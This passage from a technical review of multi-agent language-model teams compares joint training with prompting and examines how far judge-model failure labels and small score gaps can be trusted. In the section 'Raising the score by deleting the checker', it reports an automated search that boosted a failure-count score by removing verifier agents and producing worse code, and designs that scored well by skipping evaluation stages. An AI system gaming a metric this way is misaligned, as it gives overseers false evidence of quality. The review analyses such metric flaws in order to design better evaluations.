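### Where the team's lead came from

Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the 9.4-point lead. The team already led by 3.1 points after the demonstrations. Joint training then added 4.7 points to the team's score, while the solo-trained agents lost 1.6 over the same period. Without demonstrations, the team had no significant advantage and scored slightly below best-of-four. So in the maze, the team's organisation mostly followed a script that people had written, although Jha and colleagues describe it as emerging from training. The agents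 kept the two message templates from the demonstrations.

Individual reward did about as well as shared reward, and its lead over best-of-four remained significant after correction. An agent that hears about a dead end can avoid it and reach the exit itself, so communication helps even when each agent is rewarded only for its own success. Only number pooling provides evidence that a shared reward is necessary.

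The maze teams still made duplicate claims. All four agents claimed a branch before reading anyone else's claim, and 40% of these first claims duplicated a teammate's, about the rate expected if the agents had chosen randomly among three doors. Across all claims made during a search, the duplicate rate stayed at 16% to 17% throughout training.

False reports were a more serious problem. In 32% of failed teams, an agent had read that the branch containing the exit was a dead end. Teams with such a report succeeded 61% of the time, and the others 89%. Many false reports came from agents that had seen no more than half of the branch, and 65% of these reports claimed that the sender had checked every door. These cases would probably count as incomplete verification under MAST, and the messages made them worse by spreading one agent's error to the team.

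Jha and colleagues tested small models on two tasks, with one training run per condition. The six runs behind each statistical test are repeated evaluations of the same trained model on 32 problems. They show how much the score varies between evaluations, but not whether repeating the training would give the same result.

### Separating extra turns, roles and training

Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-OPD*, developed a training method for pairs of agents and compared it with nine baselines, most of which follow the design of Zhao and colleagues. The tasks were programming, where the pair is a coder and a tester, and mathematics, where one agent reasons and the other writes and runs a program. They used five training runs for each trained method.

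The table gives plain averages over their six benchmarks. It omits a method that they tested only on programming.

| Set-up (average % correct) | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, one turn | 10.5 | 24.1 |
| Single agent, revising its own work | 6.6 | 17.9 |
| Single agent, one turn + GRPO | 11.2 | 26.9 |
| Single agent, revising + GRPO | 8.6 | 24.2 |
| Prompted team | 15.4 | 29.2 |
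| Team + MAGRPO | 15.9 | 31.3 |
| Team + GRPO | 18.0 | 34.3 |
| Team + MARFT, which trains with a value model | 18.8 | 34.5 |
| Team + MAS-OPD | 21.8 | 37.3 |

Extra turns alone do not explain the team's advantage. A single agent that revised its own work did worse than one that answered once, on every benchmark and at both model sizes. Adding a second role raised the average by about 5 points without any training. But as in the study by Zhao and colleagues, the mathematics team can run programs and the single agent can't, so part of that gain may come from running programs.

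GRPO raised the team's average by 2.6 points for the smaller model and 5.1 for the larger one, compared with 0.7 and 2.8 for a single agent answering once. If individual gains carried over fully to the team, better coordination would account for the remaining gain of about 2 points at either size. This is a rough estimate, because the study doesn't include a team of solo-trained agents.

The MAS-OPD method replaces the reward with a teacher, Qwen3-14B, that scores every token the smaller models write. The score for a token is

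$$A = (\ell_{own} - \ell_{student}) + \lambda\,(\ell_{own} - \ell_{other})$$

Here ℓ_student is the log probability the student gave the token. ℓ_own is the log probability the teacher gives the same token when its instructions describe the student's role, and ℓ_other when they describe the partner's. The second bracket, weighted by λ, rewards text that suits the student's role (coder or tester) better than the partner's.

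Adding this term raised the small team's score on CodeContests from 9.33% to 11.52%. On the three programming benchmarks, the coder's accuracy working alone stayed within the normal variation between runs. The improvement therefore probably didn't come from a better coder, though it could have come from a better tester.

Zhong and colleagues also swapped the agents' roles, which lowered the accuracy of the trained teams but not of the prompted team. They argue that this rules out unsuitable prompts as the cause. But both members of the prompted team have identical weights, so swapping them changes nothing, and the comparison can't rule out that explanation.

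How agents respond when their answers conflict is a more direct measure of coordination. During training, the teacher also receives information about which agent was wrong in earlier turns, which the students never see. Teams trained this way more often revised wrong answers and kept right ones. When the teacher lacked this information, training reduced unnecessary deference, but agents were more likely to stick to a wrong answer than in any other system tested, including the untrained team.

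*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) compares a jointly trained team with a single agent trained by reinforcement learning and used in the same workflow, which is the control that MAS-OPD lacks. The single agent matched or beat the jointly trained team in two of the workflows, one in which agents vote and one in which an orchestrator directs workers.

Joint training did better only where an evaluator and a generator had separate weights and responded to each other over several turns. The evaluator learned when to ask for another attempt, and the generator learned to complete the task on later attempts. The solo-trained agent learned neither. Zhao and colleagues' Plan-Path team, where solo training achieved little, also passed work back and forth between two roles.

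### When joint training should help in theory

Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, calculated how many examples a single agent or a team needs to learn a task. They divide the answer into K consecutive parts, with a separate specialist for each. The target is to come within ε of the best achievable reward. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their upper bounds are

$$n_{single} \sim \frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{independent} \sim \frac{\max_i d_i}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{dependent} \sim \frac{K^2\sum_i d_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

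where d measures the size of the single agent's trainable part and d_i that of specialist i. If the parts are independent, the team needs only enough examples for its largest specialist. If each part depends on earlier ones, errors can pass from one specialist to the next. The bound then requires each specialist to be K times as accurate, which takes K² times as many examples.

If four specialists are each a quarter of the single agent's size, the team's bound is a quarter of the single agent's when the parts are independent and 16 times the single agent's when they are dependent. If each specialist is as large as the single agent, as when a team consists of full copies of one model, the team's bound equals the single agent's with independent parts and is 64 times as high with dependent parts.

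Few real tasks divide perfectly. Su and Wu use α for the largest error that results from scoring the parts as if they were independent. Ignoring logarithms again, the team keeps its advantage if

$$\frac{\max_i d_i}{d} \leq \left(1 - \frac{2\alpha}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

For four quarter-sized specialists, the error α can be at most a quarter of ε, the allowed gap from the best reward. To come within 0.1 of the best reward, the team can therefore have an error of at most 0.025.

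These are upper bounds on the number of examples needed, so a higher bound for a team doesn't prove that it needs more. Su and Wu therefore also ran experiments, including some with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. They created independent parts by joining several questions together, and dependent parts by splitting a solution into thinking and solving. The team learned more efficiently than the single agent when the parts were independent, but less efficiently when they were dependent. However, Su and Wu describe the specialists as trained sequentially, so the experiments may provide little evidence about the effects of practising together.

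Su and Wu's theory assumes that every agent sees the whole problem and all earlier output, so one agent could do the entire job. In number pooling no agent could, so the work had to be divided. The theory therefore doesn't conflict with the number-pooling results, even though the agents depended on one another completely and joint training helped a great deal. The evaluator and generator results are harder to reconcile with the theory, because joint training did better although a single model could have handled the whole task. The theory and these results can both hold, since the theory concerns how many examples a team needs, and a team that learns slowly may eventually reach a higher score.

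## How much better prompts can achieve without training

A developer can try to fix a team of agents that keeps failing by changing its instructions or workflow, without training the model. If a trained team beats a badly prompted one, a few more lines of instructions might have achieved the same improvement, so trained teams should also be compared with well-prompted ones.

Changes of this kind can have very large effects. On Li and colleagues' hidden-profile tasks, teams of agents went from almost always wrong to usually right once every agent had to disclose its facts at the start. But the researchers knew what to fix because they had built the tasks around unshared facts, while most developers have to find the problem first.

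### Rewriting roles and workflows by hand

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the systems they studied for MAST. One was ChatDev, which imitates a software company with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. In some runs, the product officer ended a discussion with the chief executive before they had covered all the requirements. The researchers rewrote the role prompts so that only the senior agent could end a conversation, and told the checking agents to look for edge cases. On ProgramDev, a set of 32 small programming tasks, the success rate rose from 25.0% to 34.4%.

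They also changed the workflow, which had gone through each stage once. In the new version, the work goes back for revision until the technology officer confirms that the team has dealt with every review comment or the maximum number of rounds is reached. This version solved 40.6% of the tasks, 15.6 points more than the original, which is a gain of five tasks.

The other system was AG2, used here for school mathematics. A clearer prompt with a section on verification raised accuracy by about 5 points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Dividing the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier raised it by about as much with GPT-4o but by less than a point with GPT-4, so the benefit of a workflow may depend on the model.

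Cemri and colleagues concluded that simple fixes were not enough to make teams reliable. Still, ChatDev's gain is about as large as the smallest gain ProST achieved over prompted teams by fine-tuning, and larger than any programming gain Zhao and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter team made through joint training. The tasks and models differ, so these figures don't show which method is better, but they do show that a prompted team's score depends a good deal on who wrote the prompts.

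### Letting a program search for better instructions

In December 2025, Cemri, Pan and colleagues, in *Automating Algorithm Discovery*, replaced this hand-tuning with OpenEvolve, an open-source search program. It asks a language model for small edits to a team's code, tests each new version and builds on the ones that score well. The starting team had a coder, a tester and a reviewer, and the score came from MAST labels:

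$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+n}$$

Here n is the number of MAST failure modes that the judge model finds in a run. The starting team had 38 failures across six ProgramDev tasks, or 6.3 per run, which gives a score of 0.136. After 46 rounds of edits the score was 0.50, equivalent to one failure per run. The case study highlights four of the edits:

| Round | Change | Failures it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
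| 16 | Prompts forbid work outside the role, so the coder may not plan, review or explain | Disobeying the role, task derailment |
| 22 | A fourth agent, the verifier, gives a pass or fail verdict | Missing verification |
| 30 | Each message goes to a named recipient, and failed work goes back to the coder and tester | Failures between agents |
| 46 | The reviewer's code checks for syntax errors before calling the model | Faulty verification |

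Cemri and colleagues call the restrictive prompts the most effective single change, but elsewhere in the piece they credit verification and communication rather than prompt tweaks. They did not remove the edits one at a time, so either explanation could be right.

The new verifier also checks less than its name suggests. It confirms that the code and the tests have valid syntax, that the tests contain a test function or an assertion, and that they mention at least one function from the code. It never runs the code or the tests, so a function that subtracts when it should add would pass if a test mentioned it. The reviewer of the chess program in the original MAST study was similarly limited, confirming only that the code compiled.

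Task success improved much less than the failure score. In *Let the Barbarians In*, a paper on automated design that includes this case, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) list a 7% improvement on ProgramDev, in under two hours and for at most $15. They also ran three search programs, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 3. All six combinations averaged below the human-designed system's score of 0.380, with averages from 0.188 to 0.333. The best combination's scores varied widely over its three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so the 7% may come from one good run.

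### Raising the score by deleting the checker

In the search described above, OpenEvolve added a verifier, but its list of things to change did not include the number of agents. When Cemri and colleagues also let it search over the number and combination of agents, it deleted the agents that checked the code and left a team of two coders. The score again reached about 0.5, but the team wrote worse code.

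The formula makes this easy. Suppose a run has four failures:

- The coder misses a requirement.
- The tester approves a faulty result.
- The reviewer rewrites the code, which is not its job.
- The coder ignores the reviewer's comment.

The score is 1/5, or 0.2. Without the tester and reviewer, three of these failures cannot happen, so the score rises to 0.5 even though the coder still misses the requirement. A strict judge might add a label for missing verification, but the score would still rise to 0.33.

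The formula gives every failure mode the same weight and doesn't measure whether the program works. It also rewards the last repairs most, since going from seven failures to six adds less than 0.02, while going from one to none adds 0.5. When a search is near the top of the scale, the formula therefore strongly rewards any change that removes the final label, however it does so.

Adding task success to the score helps but does not remove the problem. The case study's template for developers gives one point for a completed task and subtracts 0.25 for each failure. A team that completes the task with five failures therefore gets −0.25, which is lower than the 0 for a team that does nothing and receives no failure labels. Cemri and colleagues also recommend fixed rules, such as rejecting any design without verification. Some designs in Cheng and colleagues' experiments got high scores by skipping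 a stage of the evaluation, so the rules have to cover the scoring process too.

Failure labels can still help guide a search. In the second part of *Automating Algorithm Discovery*, Kadakia, Cemri and colleagues evolved teams of agents for olympiad mathematics. When the search used MAST labels as feedback, the final team reached 33% accuracy, higher than the team from a search that used only whether each answer was right. Accuracy is a better final test here than the number of failure labels, because deleting a verifier could lower that number without correcting any answers.

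### The cost of sharing a task that one agent can solve

Sun and colleagues tested prompts on the 32 tasks they use to measure the collaboration tax, the gap between a solo agent's score and a pair's. The pair consists of two copies of the same model, which exchange messages until one submits an answer. The solo agent may revise its answer once, because a conversation gives the pair several passes over the problem.

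The tasks fall into three types. In spatial tasks, such as finding a path, the agents may describe the same place differently. One might count rows from the top of a map and the other from the bottom, so they agree on "row 2" but mean different rows. In relational tasks, the agents answer questions about links between items, which they may name or classify differently. In constraint tasks, they must find an assignment that satisfies a set of rules, and each agent knows only some of the rules.

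The 11 models ranged from small ones such as Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them lost the largest share of their solo score on spatial tasks and the smallest on constraint tasks. The weakest models lost about half their solo score overall. Two copies of GPT-5 working together scored 93.2%, while two copies of GPT-4.1-nano scored 35.2%.

Pairing GPT-4.1-nano with a stronger model, GPT-5, raised the score far more than any prompt did, to between 70.6% and 75.6% depending on which model spoke first. But a developer with access to GPT-5 would do better to use two copies of it, or one copy with all the information.

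To find out where conversations went wrong, Sun and colleagues sorted 700 descriptions of failures into 16 themes, which they arranged in four stages:

| Stage | What a successful pair does | Nearest MAST failure |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Makes only claims that it can trace to the information given | None |
| Querying | Asks the partner for specific missing facts | Fail to ask for clarification |
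| Integration | Combines facts from both halves before deciding | Ignored other agent's input |
| Re-derivation | Recomputes the partner's answer before accepting it | No or incomplete verification |

They call this a cascade because an early error can ruin the later stages. If an agent invents the value of a cell on the map, combining and rechecking the facts may only spread the error. Most failed conversations went wrong in at least two stages.

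### Four clauses added to the prompt

Sun and colleagues then added one clause to the prompt for each stage. This raised the pairs' average score by 7.9 points and closed 38.3% of the gap between pairs and lone agents (95% confidence interval about 24% to 52%). An improvement of that proportion would take a pair from 60% to about 71.5% on a task where a lone agent scores 90%.

They also left out each clause in turn. The table shows the percentage of the gap that each version closed:

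| Clauses in the prompt | Spatial | Relational | Constraint | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 27.1 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 38.3 |
| No grounding clause | 37.3 | −2.4 | 45.6 | 27.7 |
| No querying clause | 12.1 | 18.4 | 28.2 | 18.4 |
| No integration clause | 30.3 | 27.5 | 55.2 | 36.3 |
| No re-derivation clause | 2.3 | 2.8 | 29.4 | 9.9 |

The re-derivation clause matters most. Without it, the other three close only about a tenth of the gap. Sun and colleagues conclude that each task family has its own bottleneck: re-derivation for spatial tasks, grounding for relational ones and querying for constraint ones. However, in the relational and constraint families, leaving out re-derivation hurts almost as much as leaving out the supposed bottleneck. The intervals for those two families are also very wide. For relational tasks, the effect of all four clauses is 41.4%, plus or minus 38 points.

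The integration clause made little difference, although a lack of integration was the best single predictor of the gap in the original conversations. A failure that often accompanies bad results is therefore not always the most worthwhile to fix. This is a reason to be cautious about lists of failure rates.

Part of the problem may not be about teamwork, since the most useful clause is an instruction to recompute an answer, which a lone agent can also do. But agents in a team have to apply it to a partner's claim, and the solo agents had already had a chance to check their own work. The clauses probably also make the agents write more, so part of the gain may come from extra computation.

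Three of the four stages correspond to failures that became less common after CoSIR training: failing to ask, ignoring input and not verifying. CoSIR raised Qwen3-8B's score on the collaboration tax tasks by 3.3 points, less than half the average gain from the four clauses. The two figures come from different experiments on different sets of models, so they do not show that the clauses work better than training. Chen and colleagues could test this by giving the clauses to Qwen3-8B before and after CoSIR training. Other workflow changes may not help, since the Theory-of-Mind method lowered the same model's score on these tasks and TalkHier left it unchanged.

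### Untrained language models and trained agents in one world

A single benchmark compares prompted language models with agents trained to work together. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduced ALEM, a survival game in which agents explore, mine, build, trade and fight. Some jobs require several agents to act at the same moment, and others need one agent to start and another to finish within a short time. In the Hard setting, more jobs need the whole team, the time limits are shorter, and an agent that attempts another's speciality usually fails.

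The scores below are percentages of the maximum reward on Hard. The base score covers ordinary progress in the game, and the coordination score covers achievements that depend on agents working together.

| Team on Hard | Base (%) | Coordination (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no training in the game | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4, no training in the game | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Best conventional agents after a billion training steps | – | 17.6 |

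Gemini coordinated as well as agents trained for a billion steps. GPT-5.4 made almost as much ordinary progress as Gemini, but its coordination score was less than a quarter of Gemini's, so playing the game well does not guarantee good coordination.

The comparison is limited because the trained agents are not language models. They are conventional reinforcement-learning agents that start with no knowledge of the world, while Gemini starts with a vast amount and also receives the rules in writing. The result shows what a strong model can do with a prompt, but not how much Gemini would gain from joint training. Both also have much room to improve. A team of three of the researchers scored 22.1% of the total reward on Hard after fewer than 500 of the game's 10,000 steps, compared with Gemini's total of 15.4%.

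On ALEM's Hard setting, Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, had a coordination score of 0.7% when its prompt contained only the rules of the underlying game. It scored 8.8% when Tessera and colleagues added the rules for coordination and cues about which targets needed teamwork. Much of that gain comes from information that no agent could have guessed, so a prompted team without it would look bad at coordination for reasons unrelated to its skill.

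### Conditions for a fair prompted baseline

The trained and prompted teams should start from the same weights, as they do in most studies of joint training but not in ALEM. Model size also matters. The untrained Qwen3-0.6B teams in *s3* almost always failed at number pooling, although their prompt told them to share their numbers. Training can greatly improve a model that follows instructions this badly, but that gain is weak evidence of how much training would help a model that follows them well.

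A workflow that adds drafts, reviews or private notes uses more computation on every task, while a trained team may need no more calls than it did before training. Experimenters should give both teams the same number of calls and also compare token counts, because an instruction to recompute an answer can lengthen each call.

Comparisons often allow many attempts to improve a team through training but only one attempt at the prompt. Zhang and colleagues added instructions against idle replies, which narrowed the difference in influence without removing it, but a few extra lines are a weak test of what prompts can do. A better baseline would search over prompts using the same practice tasks and a similar number of runs as training. This need not take many runs. CoSIR trained on 180 games, and a 46-round search that tried each version once on six tasks would use 276 runs. *Multi-Agent Design*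 describes a suitable procedure that tunes the prompts of individual parts, then the team's structure, and then the prompts of the whole workflow.

The tuning should begin with the answer format. *MASLab* (2025), a shared code base for testing agent teams, examined the failures of AgentVerse, a prompted team running on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Format errors made up about 22% of its failures on hard science questions and 57% on mathematics. In those runs the team never produced a usable answer, often because a model had not listed the agents it had recruited in the required form. A trained team would soon learn the format from its reward, and the experimenter could mistake the improvement for better coordination.

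The trained team should also be tested with the tuned prompt. Suppose an untrained team scores 40% with the original prompt and 55% with the tuned one, and training raises these scores to 60% and 62%. Training then adds 20 points with the original prompt but only 7 with the tuned one, so tuning the prompt alone achieves most of what training does. If the trained team instead scored 75% with the tuned prompt, training would still add 20 points, and the prompt and the training would be fixing different problems. The final scores should come from tasks not used in the prompt search or the training, and should measure finished work rather than failure labels.

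## How far the failure labels and small differences can be trusted

Most of the failure rates for trained teams come from judge models, and many of the changes in those rates are only a few percentage points. Judge errors or chance could produce changes that small. The apparent size of a change can also depend on what the researchers count.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cemri and colleagues checked two kinds of agreement for MAST. Their human annotators reached a kappa of 0.88 with one another. Their judge model, o1, agreed with the human labels on 94% of its yes-or-no decisions, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by luck:

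$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of decisions on which two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own rate of yes answers but gave them at random.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters because most failure modes are absent from most conversations. The judge's published scores imply that people marked a failure in about 16% of the decisions and the judge in about 14%. Two labellers answering at random at those rates would agree about 74.5% of the time, nearly always on "no". With an observed agreement of 0.94, kappa is (0.94 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.76, which matches the reported value apart from rounding. A judge that always answered "no" would match the human labels 84% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

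The 0.88 comes from only 15 conversations, which the annotators labelled while they were still refining the definitions. On systems outside the original set, the kappa was 0.79. The judge's figures also cover all 14 failure modes together, so its accuracy on a rare one could still be poor.

Other researchers have found lower agreement on similar judgements. Sun and colleagues asked four experts whether agents made only claims they could trace to their information. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.398. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators used four categories derived from MAST and reached 0.62 on the main category of each failure. In 74% of cases, all three chose the same point in the record as the source of the failure.

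Annotators agree more on broad categories of failure than on specific failures. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, the average overlap between annotators' sets of labels was 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for specific errors, where 1 means identical sets. So a change in a whole MAST category is probably more reliable than a change in one of its modes.

### A different judge or different conversations

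These figures apply only to o1. Chen and colleagues, MARSHAL and ProST each used a different judge. All three also judged conversations from newly trained models, which may write differently from the models in MAST's validation set.

*MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters in a related task, which is to find individual errors in a team's record. The main judge was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and three other models relabelled 90 of the records it had judged. At least three of the four judges agreed on 174 errors, and Gemini had found 157 of them. Those 157 were only 69% of the errors Gemini had marked, and at most one other judge agreed with it on each of the rest. The judges mostly agreed on clear errors, such as a malformed command. They disagreed on how minor an error could be and still count, and on whether to count a repeated mistake once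 or several times.

If the same judge reads the conversations from before and after training, a strict or lenient standard affects both failure rates. Comparing rates across studies with different judges is much less reliable, because equally good teams could get a rate of 23% for ignored input from one judge and 30% from another.

A single judge can also give inconsistent answers. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), repeated samples from GPT-5.1 attributed the same failure to different steps, much as human experts did. *MAESTRO* gave several judges identical inputs and definitions, and they still disagreed about the details. The paper also warns that a judge may count a run as successful because the right answer appears somewhere in the record, even if the team did not submit it.

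Another response is to change the list of failures. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), a later project from the group behind MAST, derives a separate list from each system's records. This may describe a particular team better, but it complicates comparing prompted and trained teams, because a list derived only from the prompted team's records could miss new problems caused by training, such as idle agents. Researchers would need to derive one list from both teams' records and apply it to both teams.

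### How judge errors distort a difference

Two numbers describe a judge's errors on a given failure. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real failures that the judge marks. Specificity is the share of conversations without the failure that it correctly leaves unmarked. If the failure is present in a proportion p of conversations, the proportion the judge marks is

$$m = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p) = (1 - Sp) + (Se + Sp - 1)\,p$$

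where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. The term (1 − Sp) is the same before and after training, so it cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other:

$$\Delta_{observed} = (Se + Sp - 1)\,\Delta_{true}$$

Cemri and colleagues' judge had a sensitivity of 0.77, and its other scores imply a specificity of about 0.97. The multiplier is therefore about 0.74. Suppose training really cuts ignored input from 30% of conversations to 20%:

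| Per 100 conversations | Real failures marked | False alarms | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 30 with the failure | 23.1 | 2.1 | 25.2% |
| After: 20 with the failure | 15.4 | 2.4 | 17.8% |

The observed fall is 7.4 points, about three quarters of the real one. With a weaker judge (sensitivity 0.6, specificity 0.9), the same improvement would appear as a fall of 5 points.

False alarms are a bigger problem when failures are rare. If 2% of conversations contain a failure, the first judge marks about 4.5% as failures, and two thirds of those labels are wrong.

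The published improvements are underestimates, as this calculation might suggest, only if the judge makes errors at the same rates before and after training. Suppose the real rate stays at 20%, but the trained agents write in a style that raises false alarms from 3% to 8% of the conversations without the failure. The observed rate then rises from 17.8% to 21.8%. This false 4-point increase is larger than the 3.5-point fall in ignored input after CoSIR training. Researchers could check for such a shift by asking people to label random conversations from before and after training without knowing which are which.

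### Chance and a two-point rise

After CoSIR training, premature termination rose from 6.8% to 8.8% of conversations. Assume, purely for illustration, that each rate comes from 1,000 independent conversations. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.068 \times 0.932}{1000} + \frac{0.088 \times 0.912}{1000}} \approx 0.012$$

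or 1.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from about −0.3 to +4.3 points. It includes zero, so even with 1,000 conversations per side, this rise could be due to chance. The interval would exclude zero with about 1,400 per side. A study designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size would need about 2,800.

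Under the same assumption, the fall in ignored input has a standard error of 1.9 points, and its interval also includes zero. Even if training changed nothing, 14 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have about a 50% chance of producing at least one false positive. With 1,000 conversations per side, none of the changes in individual modes would remain significant after correcting for 14 tests. The 5.8-point fall in inter-agent misalignment would remain significant after correcting for the three categories, so it is better evidence of a real change.

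The conversations are also not fully independent. HiddenBench has 65 problems and SplitQA has 70, so 1,000 conversations would include many attempts at the same problem. Such attempts tend to go wrong in similar ways and provide less information than attempts at different problems. But using the same problems before and after training removes some of the variation. Comparing results problem by problem could account for both effects.

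### Share of conversations or share of labels

CoSIR's rates are shares of conversations. By contrast, the percentages for each mode in Cemri and colleagues' overview of MAST add up to 100, so they are shares of all the failure labels. A share of labels can change because other failures became more or less common. In each row below, 20 of 100 conversations contain ignored input:

| Situation | All failure labels | Share of conversations with ignored input | Ignored input as a share of labels |
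|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 20% | 20% |
| After training, if other failures increase | 200 | 20% | 10% |
| After training, if other failures decrease | 50 | 20% | 40% |

In the second row, ignored input seems to have halved, although the agents ignore one another as often as before and make more mistakes overall. In the third row, the team has improved, but ignored input appears twice as common. The 11.5% reduction in the MARSHAL study could be in either kind of share.

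Some studies label only failed runs, which causes a similar problem. Suppose a team fails 50 of 100 tasks, and 20 of the failed runs contain ignored input. After training, it fails 20 tasks, and 12 of those runs contain ignored input. The share of failed runs with this label has risen from 40% to 60%, although the number of such runs has fallen from 20 to 12.

*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which trains agents to decide when to consult a stronger model, assigns each failed run one main failure label and lists any other failures separately. It reports 87.5% agreement on the exact main label. It also cautions that readers need to know how much each team communicated before comparing the teams' failures.

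### Large gaps between equivalent set-ups

Task scores do not depend on a judge model to classify failures, but they also vary between runs. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) measured this variation on the retail part of τ²-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer-service requests. A program checks whether the shop's database ends in the correct state. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 played both the agent and the customer.

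The study was designed to test ways of learning from a previous agent's failure. Each of 100 tasks had two attempts. If the first failed, the software saved its last three actions. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared three set-ups:

- **No coordination:** the second attempt does not use the saved actions.
- **Pull:** the second attempt begins with a summary of them in its prompt.
- **Intercept:** the software adds a warning if the agent repeats one of them.

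On the first attempt there are no saved actions, so all three set-ups give the agent the same instructions and tools. Any difference in their first-attempt scores must come from something other than coordination. Each set-up faces the same tasks, so only tasks with different outcomes affect the gap. In the first round, the agent without coordination succeeded on 21 tasks that the agent with intercept failed, and the reverse happened on 11, which produced a 10-point gap even though neither agent was coordinating.

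Pull and intercept differed even more. Pull succeeded on 27 tasks where intercept failed, and intercept succeeded on 9 where pull failed, a gap of 18 points with a p-value of 0.012 after correction for three comparisons. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy at first suspected that pull's software might have a small effect even with nothing saved. They then repeated the experiment on the same tasks with a second seed, which gave fresh model responses. Pull now trailed intercept by 3 points, and the corrected p-value was 1.0.

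| First-attempt comparison | First seed | Second seed | Both seeds combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination minus intercept | +10 | 0 | +5 |
| Pull minus no coordination | +8 | −3 | +2.5 |
| Pull minus intercept | +18 | −3 | +7.5 |

The gaps ranged from −3 to +18 points, and none was significant with both seeds combined. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy treat only the first comparison as fully equivalent, because pull runs some extra code even when it adds nothing to the prompt. The combined gap in the first comparison has a 95% interval of −2 to +12 points.

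These gaps are large partly because 100 tasks are few. If the two set-ups are equally good and have different outcomes on a proportion d of n tasks, the standard error of the gap is about

$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

When outcomes differ on 32% of 100 tasks, the standard error of the gap is 5.7 points, so a 10-point gap is less than two standard errors. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which is meant to make its output less random, did not prevent the variation. The company's service does not guarantee identical output, and once the simulated customer phrases a request differently, the conversations diverge.

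Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculate how many tasks a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from a baseline of 50%:

| Real improvement (points) | Tasks per set-up, different tasks | Tasks, same tasks for both |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,565 | 1,003 |
| 10 | 388 | 249 |
| 15 | 170 | 110 |
| 20 | 93 | 61 |

The retail benchmark has only 114 tasks, so a single run can't reliably detect an improvement of 10 points.

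Coordination had no detectable benefit on second attempts, where it could have helped. In the first round, all three set-ups succeeded on 54% of second attempts. When Kaliyev and Maryanskyy looked only at tasks that had failed the first time, outcomes differed on only 8 to 17 tasks in each comparison, too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

They also list ten published gains from coordination methods, seven of which are smaller than 12 points. They stress that this doesn't make those gains false, because the studies used other models, tasks and measures. The amount of variation depends on the setting. On 30 airline tasks, the first-attempt gaps were close to zero. With a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, they ranged from 3.3 to 20 points on 30 retail tasks. None of these experiments involved training, which would add another source of variation.

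### Failures inside successful runs

Fewer failure labels are less persuasive as evidence of improvement because labelled failures don't usually lead to bad results. Huang and colleagues studied "implicit failures", local mistakes that do not decide the outcome on their own. They collected 1,828 runs, including 1,048 from MAST's data, and found at least one such mistake in 54.3% of successful runs and 75.2% of failed ones. The difference is partly due to the mix of systems, since one coding system contributed 223 runs, all of them failures, and about a quarter of all the mistakes.

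A count that treats all these mistakes alike is a poor measure of the damage they did, because teams often dealt with them. The agent that made the mistake corrected it in about 20% of cases and found a way around it in another 14%. A fellow agent repaired it in only 1.4% of cases, and a managing agent stepped in for about 10%. In 18% of cases, the mistake remained and affected later work. Most of the rest were trivial, such as a harmless repeated action.

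The study of communication failures found an even higher rate in successful debates. A model labelled 500 of them without knowing their outcomes and found at least one error in 91.2%. Some kinds of error were much more common in failed debates, while others were equally common in both:

| Error (% of debates) | Successful | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35 | 35 |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39 | 38 |
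| Consensus | 51 | 93 |
| Failure to recover or correct | 37 | 94 |
| Coordination | 14 | 53 |
| Premature consensus | 20 | 71 |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8 | 60 |

Training agents to make fewer reasoning errors might therefore do little to improve debate results, and teaching them to reconsider a wrong framing might help much more. The table can't establish this, because a debate that ends with the wrong answer almost by definition contains a failure to correct it.

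Huang and colleagues tested whether mistakes caused failures by replaying failed runs. They stopped a run just before a mistake, had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a corrected version of that step, and let the team continue. As a control, they replayed the same run with the mistake left in. On multiple-choice questions with one two-agent team, 42% of failed runs succeeded after the correction, compared with 1% in the control. Correcting a mistake can therefore make a large difference, although a strong model's correction may also have given the team part of the solution.

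The benefit of correcting mistakes varied widely between teams. For a web-research team, replaying failed runs with the mistakes corrected rescued 5.8% of them, while replaying them with the mistakes left in rescued 9.5%. For the two-agent team on school mathematics, replaying the run with its mistake unchanged rescued 42.1%, so many of those failures would have disappeared if the team had tried again. Correcting the mistake raised the rate only to 49.4%.

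### Training against labelled mistakes

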